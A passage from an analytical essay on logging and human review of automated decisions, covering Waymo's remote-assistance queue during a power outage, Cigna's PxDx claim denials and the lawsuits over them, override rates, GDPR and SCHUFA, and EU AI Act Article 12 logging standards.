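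According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, Waymo said at the hearing that the outage had overwhelmed the system, and about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for the company's entire fleet. With more than 2,500 vehicles, that is one worker for roughly 36 cars. CBS News also mentions 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, though most cars pulled over and parked.

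A second explanation in the same report is that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. Both explanations could be true, because some cars may have waited in the queue while others could not reach it. But they call for different remedies, because extra workers cannot help a car that has no signal. In both cases, the outcome depended on what the car did when it got no answer.

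Stanford CIS also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing a street may then require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car as a separate case. The first car in the queue for help may be unable to move until a car later in the queue has moved.

On the night of the outage, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and then returned them to their depots in phases. It later began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. This should reduce requests during power cuts, but it does less for other emergencies. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam, during the city's holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports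 that Lurie then asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency responders.

Two academics had asked for more specific duties soon after the outage, Cyprus Mail reported. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted companies to prove they could handle an earthquake.

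### How many workers a fleet needs

A remote team with time to spare on an ordinary evening can fail within minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road and a remote worker needs 30 seconds to answer each request.

| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car per hour | 0.5 | 20 |
| Requests per hour from the fleet | 500 | 20,000 |
| Hours of work arriving each hour | 4.2 | 167 |
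| Workers kept busy | About 4 | About 167 |

On an ordinary evening, the operator needs slightly more than four workers because requests arrive unevenly. A car would wait 22 seconds on average with five workers and 5 seconds with six, according to a standard queueing formula. A cautious operator might employ ten, and its cars would hardly wait.

In the power cut, those ten workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If every request got instant attention, each car would drive for two and a half minutes and then spend half a minute getting its answer, so the fleet would send 333 requests a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue levels off with about 50 cars moving, 10 getting an answer and 940 waiting, each for some 47 minutes. More than 900 cars would be standing still within ten minutes.

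The queueing formula assumes that each car's requests are independent of the others'. A power cut breaks this assumption because it causes every car to request help at once. Lane keeping systems largely avoid this problem. If fog triggers 1,000 transition demands on a motorway, there are 1,000 drivers to respond. A robotaxi company saves labour by sharing a few workers among many cars, which works only while few cars need help at the same time.

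Keeping 167 workers on duty for a rare emergency would be expensive, so an operator has good reason to reduce the number of requests instead. If information about the outage cut requests to one per car per hour, they would keep about eight people busy, and the team of ten could cope. A worker could also confirm once for a whole district that the lights were out, but a mistake would affect every car there. Pausing new trips early, a milder measure than a trading firm's kill function, would keep more cars from joining the queue, but those already on the road would still need somewhere to stop.

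The operator also needs to log how many cars are waiting, how many workers are on duty and the longest wait. An individual car's recorder would show only a request and a late answer, whether a worker was slow or 900 other cars were ahead in the queue.

An operator could meet a 30-second response limit on an ordinary evening and miss it in a power cut, when many cars request help at once. An escalation rule for a fleet therefore has to set how many simultaneous requests the operator must be able to handle and when it must pause new trips. It also has to specify what a car does if it gets no answer, including when it has lost its connection. At a dark traffic light, the car could wait at the kerb before the intersection, so a late answer would delay the passenger without leaving the car in the way of a fire truck.

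## Cigna's claim denials and the legal test for real human review

Waymo's remote workers fell behind when too many cars needed help at once. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, kept up with a far heavier load by spending almost no time on each case. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

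### How PxDx worked

The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), matched claims against fixed rules and did not learn from data. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments with the diagnoses that justified each one. If the codes on a doctor's bill matched the list, the software paid the claim. Otherwise it marked the claim for denial as medically unnecessary and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds.

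Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Two others said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

The numbers came from an internal spreadsheet that listed each medical director's case count in a column headed "PxDx". Cigna sent the directors a monthly scorecard in the same format, showing how fast they had cleared their cases. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. A doctor working full time on nothing else for those two months would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

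One of those claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

People at Cigna exercised judgement mostly when deciding what to put on the list. In 2014 the company was paying for a nerve test without review. According to estimates in a presentation, adding the test to PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, while creating "a negative customer experience". Cigna added it. An audit log that began with the individual claim would omit this decision, so the log also needs to record who changed the rules, when and why.

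### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) objected to the word "algorithm" and described PxDx as software that matches codes. Matching codes by fixed rules is an algorithm by the usual definition, though Cigna is right that it is not AI. The label matters little to the patient. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

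The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* adds that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the review took place after treatment, and that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Patients who used in-network providers should not have received a bill. The company says that its directors had no incentive to deny claims and that the software automatically paid 94 percent of the claims it checked.

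That last figure is compatible with ProPublica's. If at most 6 percent of the claims ended in denial, 300,000 denials imply at least 5 million claims. But the 94 percent never reached a doctor, so they aren't evidence of how well the doctors reviewed the rest. It would be more useful to know how many of the remaining claims the doctors decided to pay.

The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's position that each unmatched claim was reviewed individually, with no more than 50 sent to a doctor at a time. The two sides therefore disagree about what the doctors did with the claims, not about whether they received them in batches.

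### The lawsuits

Six patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which of their claims could go ahead. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the order does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

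The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its directors had done so by signing the denials. The judge rejected the reading that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicted with the plan's plain language. He took the same view of a California law that reserves such denials for licensed health professionals. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

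Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because the judge accepted Cigna's account that it had not been used on them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. Cigna may well have been right, but a patient has no independent way to find out which process refused a claim. A law requiring every denial to name the process and the reviewer would remove the need to infer this from the absence of a letter.

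The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits. The remaining patients could sue Cigna for breaching its duties in running the plans, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. This review is more limited than reading the patient's file, but it could be enough where the policy covers a test only for listed diagnoses and the doctor has coded the diagnosis correctly.

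A fourth patient left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, and two remained. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. The timetable that both sides proposed in August gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond and the plaintiffs until 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

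A second proposed class action, in Connecticut, would cover everyone in the country whose claims went through PxDx. Cigna told Healthcare Dive that this "copycat suit" was baseless and that PxDx had not reviewed the claim in question.

### What to record about the reviewer

Cigna's scorecards measured how many cases each director cleared and how fast. To find out whether a director reviewed a claim, an investigator would also need to know what the director opened and what changed as a result.

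The online retailer's log has a similar gap, because the only action it records for M. Okafor is her approval of the television refund. A fuller record might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Reviewer's action |
|---|---|
| 14:05:31 | Opened the refund request |
| 14:05:44 | Opened the customer's photograph |
| 14:06:10 | Opened the customer's earlier refunds |
| 14:06:50 | Approved 1,840 dollars, the amount the agent proposed |

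The supervisor had the request open for 79 seconds and opened the two items most likely to reveal a false claim. The log cannot show that she paid attention, since a photograph can stay on a screen while its viewer is on the phone. It is better at showing that a review did not happen, because she could not have checked the crack if she had never opened the photograph.

The log should record the review time for each case, because very different reviews can produce the same average. A doctor who averages 1.2 seconds per claim may have spent 1.2 seconds on every claim, or may have signed 98 percent of them in 0.2 seconds each and studied the other 2 percent, possibly the doubtful cases, for 50 seconds each. When a reviewer signs 50 cases with one click, the log should mark them as a batch. Otherwise, the software may give each case its own timestamp, which would suggest 50 separate decisions.

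### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers overturn. A rate near zero does not by itself show whether the system is accurate, as the company may claim, or whether its reviewers approve everything, as a critic may claim.

Suppose two systems each propose 10,000 denials. The accurate one gets 100 wrong and the poor one gets 1,000 wrong. For simplicity, assume that reviewers never overturn a correct denial.

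| | Wrong denials proposed | Overturned | Override rate | Wrong denials signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewer | 100 | 90 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Accurate system, reviewer who signs everything | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Poor system, careless reviewer | 1,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 910 |

The careful reviewer and the careless one have the same override rate, but the careless one signs 91 times as many wrong denials. With the accurate system, the override rates of the careful reviewer and the reviewer who reads nothing differ by less than one percentage point. A manager could easily miss that difference, even though the reviewer who reads nothing adds no protection.

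Two further checks would distinguish these cases. In the first, an independent doctor re-examines a random sample of signed denials. A sample of 500 would contain about 46 errors with the poor system and its careless reviewer, about five with the accurate system whose reviewer signs everything, and on average fewer than one with the careful reviewer. The second check tests the reviewer separately from the system. The company plants invented claims with known errors among the real ones. If it plants 50, the careful reviewer should catch about 45, the careless one four or five, and the one who signs everything none.

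Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample because the people who appeal are not typical. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes a suit over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient needs. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90 percent of the time but that only about 0.2 percent appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980 denials. Cigna had also planned for few appeals, estimating in one document that 5 percent of people would contest a PxDx denial.

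An employer can also push the override rate down. The same article reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the tool's prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target gives even a careful reviewer a reason to agree with the system, so an auditor needs to see reviewers' targets as well as their decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also lower the override rate without any pressure from management.

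### When the law counts a decision as human

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations may not use personal data for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the person consents or another condition applies, such as necessity for a contract, according to National Law Review's summary. Because the article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could seemingly avoid it by having an employee click "approve".

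The EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. It argued that it made no decisions because each bank decided for itself whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court observed that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", even if their staff were involved. The court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

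The test in SCHUFA is how far the outcome depends on the score, so the override rate is relevant evidence. But the court set no numerical threshold, and a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also rarely override it. She could argue that she reached her own conclusions from other evidence, and a log of what she opened would support her. A bank that kept only the final decisions would have little evidence that she did.

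The wording of Article 22 may still change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in July that the European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR were still before the Council and the Parliament, and that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22 (*The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more directly in its rules on automated decision technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027 for significant decisions such as lending and hiring. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A system whose reviewers meet all three conditions falls outside the rules, so businesses have a reason to claim that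 their reviewers meet them.

As the plaintiffs describe it, PxDx would fail the second condition because the doctors analysed nothing. By Cigna's account, it might pass, depending on whether the patient's file counts as relevant information. The rules would rarely apply to health insurance claims, since California's privacy act exempts most medical information that federal health privacy law protects.

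California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is a stricter law for health insurers. It prohibits AI, algorithms and "other software tools" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, so Cigna's argument about the word "algorithm" would not help it here. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This goes further than the older law in the Cigna case, which specifies who may deny a request but not what that person must read. SB 1120 also lets the state inspect the tool. But it does not set a minimum review time or require a log of the reviewer's actions, so an inspector could examine the software and still not know whether anyone had read the patient's history.

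In January 2026, the federal government began a trial of AI-assisted review in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, started in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help check whether selected treatments, including certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, meet Medicare's coverage rules. The software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not qualify.

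This puts the human check where a mistake could deny a patient treatment. However, the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, so the clinician works for a business that gains from refusals. Medicare adjusts the payments based on the quality of the companies' work and lets providers resubmit refused requests. A professional licence shows that the clinician is qualified to review a request, but not how closely the clinician read it. To judge that, Medicare would need records of the reviews and independent checks on a sample of both refusals and approvals.

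### Surveillance and slowness

A log of every file a doctor opens also records the doctor's working day. An employer could use it to discipline staff or set quotas, and reviewers who know they are being timed may leave files open to look thorough. These are serious objections to logging, especially when reviewers have little power to refuse it.

Cigna already measured its doctors' speed and showed it to them on scorecards, so not recording what they opened did little to protect their privacy. It also removed evidence that a careful doctor could have used against an accusation of rubber-stamping. The log can also expose the employer's choices. Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 16 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring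 many more medical directors. Paying small claims without review may be cheaper, as Cigna had found before PxDx.

Companies can limit the intrusion by recording only actions inside the review software and by keeping the timings out of decisions about pay and promotion. Replacing names with codes gives reviewers limited privacy. Three directors accounted for more than 264,000 PxDx denials in early 2022, so their colleagues could easily have guessed who they were.

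The risk of delay is a good argument against minimum review times. A doctor who has seen a thousand vitamin D claims may correctly spot a missing diagnosis in 15 seconds, and forcing her to wait two minutes would only delay the next patient's claim. Very short times are still informative, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. A company can use them to choose cases for independent re-examination, in addition to a random sample, and then judge reviewers by the errors it finds. This would not penalize fast, accurate doctors or reward careless ones for leaving files open. Re-examining 500 denials at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, less than the 100 hours Cigna's doctors would have spent on all 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each.

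## Logging under the EU AI Act and its draft standards

The EU AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to record events automatically throughout its life. For most systems, it specifies the purposes of the logs but not their content. UN Regulation No. 157 lists the events an automated car must record, but the maker of a hiring tool or an insulin pump has to decide which events to log. Two draft standards describe how to draw up such a list.

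### What Article 12 requires

Article 12, on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" automatic logging over their lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) concludes from this wording that notes staff write by hand do not count, and that the duty continues across all releases until the system goes out of use.

The logs must provide a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces the text of the article in its guide to record-keeping. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

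- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer, the body that uses the system in its work, monitor its operation

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining a hiring model on a new set of applicants might be one. A log can help identify such a change only if it shows which version was running, but Article 12 does not mention versions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act does not define traceability either.

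Only remote biometric identification gets a list of fields. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Their logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system checked
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

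Normally, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The log must identify them, but the minimum list of log contents does not include what they looked at, how long they took or whether they disagreed. Similarly, Cigna could identify the doctor who signed each denial, but this did not show whether the doctor had read anything.

The third item limits the faces the deployer has to keep to those that produced a match. If a system compares 50,000 passers-by with a watchlist and finds ten matches, the minimum is ten images. This protects people who were merely walking past, but if the system failed to recognise somebody on the watchlist, a log with only the minimum would contain no image that could reveal the error.

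### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The provider must build the logging capability. Help Net Security notes that Article 13 also requires the provider to explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system in use. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, and takes on the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider.

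Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do so, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Whichever of them hosts the system will probably hold most of the logs. The retention period has to suit the system's intended purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

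The six-month minimum is short compared with the five years that high-frequency trading firms in the EU must keep their order records. Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna lasted seven months from the blood test to the outside review. In a similar dispute, a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the relevant entries before the reviewer saw the case. It might still have broken the Act, because a retention period that ends before a typical appeal hardly suits the system's purpose. But the company first decides what period is suitable, and an authority might correct that decision only after the logs are gone.

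The condition about control also leaves a gap. Suppose an insulin pump stores its logs only on the device, in a patient's home. The manufacturer does not control them, and the patient is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The pump would have to produce logs, but the Act might not require anyone to keep them unless a hospital uses the pump under its own authority.

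According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Article 21(2) gives authorities access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request, but only where the provider controls them. People affected by the system do not have this right. A rejected job applicant would have to use other law, such as the GDPR's right of access to personal data.

### The new dates

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, according to *Agentic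 process evidence* (2026).

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives practical reasons for the delay. The harmonised standards were not ready, and several member states were late in designating their supervisory authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess products before sale. Without a postponement, companies' duties would have taken effect before the technical specifications were finished and with no one in place to enforce the rules.

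Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment also lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI safety components in a group of products that includes medical devices, if the law for that sector protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and the limits. Those ranges include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. The manufacturer of a hospital's insulin pump could therefore be subject to medical device law on logging, while the hospital would still have to keep the logs under the AI Act.

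The extra time may not be enough for the logging standard. CEN plans to publish the standard, now in draft as prEN 18229-1, on 30 May 2027. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took about three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, companies could rely on the logging standard from about the start of September 2027, three months before the first deadline, but CEN and CENELEC have missed earlier dates.

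To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the draft gets a positive result at the enquiry, when national members and others comment. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If prEN 18229-1 takes this route, the first published version could contain flaws that reviewers had already pointed out.

### What ISO/IEC 24970 specifies

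ISO/IEC 24970, the international draft, contains most of the technical detail, which prEN 18229-1 incorporates by reference. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The European text has been at the enquiry stage since 28 May 2026.

CEN's free sample of the international text dates from November 2025, one stage before the final draft, and ends before the clauses on triggers, content and access. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, summarised those clauses in *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), but the final draft may differ on all three.

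A trigger is a condition that makes a log entry mandatory. The draft sorts triggers into three groups, which the last column applies to an invented hiring tool:

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | The software cannot read an applicant's CV |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended domain, model drift (a change in the model's behaviour over time) | The share of women among the top 20 applicants falls from 45 to 30 percent in a month |
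| Human oversight | Interventions and audits | A recruiter moves an applicant from rank 60 to the interview list |

The draft distinguishes required from recommended information. According to VDE, logs must capture the details of an error and how the system handled it, including retries, fallbacks, messages to the user, escalation and recovery. They must also capture times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Much of this information concerns software errors, but a system can do harm without one. For example, if a pump correctly calculates a dose from a false glucose reading, there is no error code to log.

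The sample is surprisingly loose about timestamps. It says that entries "should" have them, which in standards is a recommendation, as a requirement would use "shall". If a company does use timestamps, their accuracy must suit the event and the system's purpose, and the company must justify its choice in the technical documentation. VDE, by contrast, lists timestamps among the information that logs must capture. EU trading rules give a figure for accuracy, such as 100 microseconds, which an inspector can check without first deciding what is suitable.

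The organisation's own rules determine who may read, write or delete logs. Third parties get access only if they have permission and can both store the logs securely and delete them once they no longer need them. Companies should keep logs for the long term only if regulation or legal proceedings require it.

These rules leave the operator considerable power over a log that may document its own conduct, and Article 12 does not require the log to be tamper-proof. An unsigned log can still have value as evidence, since courts often have to weigh imperfect records and the log may agree with a bank statement or a hospital chart. The Help Net Security article, whose author is developing a tool that signs log entries, goes too far in arguing that a log has no such value if someone could alter it unnoticed. But an operator with only its own unprotected log would struggle to answer an accusation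 that it changed an entry. A hash chain, in which each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, would make such a change detectable.

### From a hazardous situation to a log entry

prEN 18229-1 starts from what could go wrong. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it. The method has four steps:

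1. The provider identifies hazardous situations through its risk management, which has a separate draft standard.
2. It sets the level of traceability by answering questions about the characteristics of those situations.
3. It chooses the events to log.
4. It continually reassesses the choice.

The first question in the draft's table of traceability levels is whether any possible harm is irreversible. If so, there is a duty to keep logs until somebody can identify and attribute the harm. The free sample stops there, so only buyers of the draft can see the other questions. The table of contents, published by CEN's German member DIN, shows that the draft then groups events according to Article 12: hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by deployers.

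AESIA's guide contains a good case for trying out the method, an AI system that gives insulin to diabetic patients. The guide is not binding, and AESIA wrote it before the May 2026 draft appeared. It suggests logging:

- the time, type and amount of each dose
- the patient's blood glucose before and after
- alerts about dangerous patterns, such as frequent doses within a short period
- interactions with other medicines or treatments
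- other relevant events, such as changes to the prescription or the patient's diet

Suppose that the glucose sensor fails one night and reports about 220 milligrams per decilitre when the true value is 75. Doctors usually aim for 70 to 180, so the system gives insulin to a patient who needs none. The log might look like this:

| Time | Glucose before | Insulin | Glucose after | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
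| 02:10 | 221 | 1.5 units | 219 | |
| 02:40 | 219 | 1.5 units | 223 | |
| 03:10 | 223 | 1.5 units | 220 | Frequent doses |

From these entries, the system appears to have treated high glucose sensibly. The readings barely moved after three doses, which is suspicious, but an investigator could not tell from the log whether the sensor was faulty and the patient received too much insulin, or the tube was blocked and the patient received none.

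A manufacturer that started from the hazardous situation would identify other fields to log. If the hazard is that the sensor reads too high while the patient is asleep, the log needs to include the sensor's signal quality. If the pump delivers less than the system ordered, the log needs confirmation of delivery as well as the order. CEN's draft lists changes in data quality as an example of an event, and it also counts the absence of an expected change, such as when glucose does not fall after a dose. AESIA's item for other relevant events could cover all of this, but only if the manufacturer thinks to include it.

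Two more fields are missing from AESIA's insulin list. It omits the model's version and settings, which AESIA's general list of useful fields includes, so an investigator could not check whether an update caused the problem. It also omits any response to an alert, so the log would not show whether the patient silenced the alert at 03:10, slept through it or was already unconscious.

Death or brain damage from an overdose is irreversible, so the retention rule would apply. The rule would be easy to satisfy, because a family or hospital would usually discover the harm within hours and an investigation might take months. It would be harder to satisfy if a patient received slightly too little insulin for many years. This can permanently damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and a doctor may not find the damage for a decade. Read literally, the draft would require the manufacturer to keep the logs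 for at least that long.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. One entry every five minutes comes to about 1.05 million in ten years, which at 200 bytes each would take up some 210 megabytes. But ten years of such entries would show when a patient slept, ate and fell ill. The manufacturer could replace older entries with daily summaries of glucose, insulin and software version. These might be enough to identify the cause of a harm that developed slowly, but they would lack the detail needed to investigate a particular night. A standard could settle this by setting separate retention periods for full entries and summaries.

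The last step, reassessment, matters because providers learn about hazards from use. If several hospitals report false readings from one batch of sensors, the manufacturer should start logging the batch number. That will help with the next incident, but logs from the earlier ones will still lack the number.

### Who decides which events count

No single list of log fields would suit both an insulin pump and a hiring tool, and a detailed list in the Act would be slow to update. The biometric list shows that lawmakers can specify fields when the use is narrow. For other uses, it makes sense for the law to set the purposes of logging and leave the detail to standards and providers.

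Under this approach, a provider who overlooks a hazard will probably also fail to log the events that would reveal it. The results of monitoring based on that log will then look reassuring. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it listed its existing controls without asking what would happen if its router malfunctioned.

Article 12 leaves providers many choices about logging, including in recruitment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for providers that use large language models. They have to decide how detailed the logs should be, which events the system captures automatically, who can read or export the logs, and whether anything detects tampering. Another question is whether timestamps, model versions and processing stages are enough to reconstruct a chain of events. Often they won't be, because a ranking depends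 on what the applicant and the employer wrote, but two providers could give opposite answers and both argue that they comply.

These choices matter more when a system uses outside components. A hiring tool, for example, may send each CV to another company's language model and receive a score. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the Act treats this chain of services as one AI system with one provider and one deployer. The model may be updated while the hiring company's own software stays the same. If the rankings suddenly change, nobody can tell which part caused it unless the log records each call, the answer and the model's version.

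*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that used one tool, Langfuse, for both debugging and compliance with Article 12. Langfuse is open source and shows developers a language model's inputs and outputs. The chief technology officer allowed only one more day for the remaining work because a longer delay could have caused the company to miss a customer's deadline. Using one tool for both purposes is efficient, but a team with a day to finish and no required fields will probably log whatever the debugging tool already captures, which may not be what a customer or an authority needs in a dispute.

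The ISO/IEC draft offers some protection by requiring the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log. An authority can then challenge the criteria before an accident exposes a missing field. This works best if the provider also documents the events it considered and rejected.

### Failures that a system log can miss

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that typical logs are insufficient for compliance where people and AI work together in high-risk settings. Such logs contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, versions and errors, but even a complete record of the software may leave out how people used it. According to the paper, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises.

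Suppose a hiring tool ranks 200 applicants. The employer's policy describes the ranking as advice, but the recruiter opens only the top 20 applications and rejects the rest together. The system log contains 200 CVs, 200 scores, one model version and no errors. These entries are accurate, but they don't show that the software in effect decided 180 cases. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that fact could determine whether the rejections legally count as automated decisions.

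The paper proposes a minimum record with six items. The second column applies them to this example:

| Item | What the log would record |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | When the decision passed from the software to the recruiter, if it did |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared as advice; in practice, it rejected everyone below rank 20 |
| Oversight checkpoints | Which applications the recruiter opened before deciding |
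| Repair episodes | The recruiter noticed that the software had misread a foreign degree and corrected it |
| Grounding signals (signs of a shared understanding of the task) | The recruiter confirmed the job requirements that the software had used |
| Ownership of the final decision | The name of the person responsible for each rejection |

The practical argument is stronger than the legal one. Article 12 requires traceability of the system's functioning, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* interprets its three purposes as applying to the system as a whole. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a better legal basis in Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight. It argues that a company can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still be unable to show that effective oversight was possible. On this view, the recruiter's employer may have complied with Article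 12 but would have trouble showing that it complied with Article 14.

The ICML paper supports its proposal with a made-up hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. These two examples can show that such failures happen, but not how common they are or whether investigators would reach better conclusions with the longer record. The claims reviews at Cigna also give the argument some support, because the most important fact there was what the doctors opened.

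The draft ISO/IEC 24970 closes part of the gap by making human intervention a trigger for logging, with a user override as an example. This trigger would not apply to the recruiter who accepts the ranking without reading the applications, because that recruiter overrides nothing. To detect passive acceptance, the log also has to record approvals and what the reviewer opened before approving.

### Keeping less personal data

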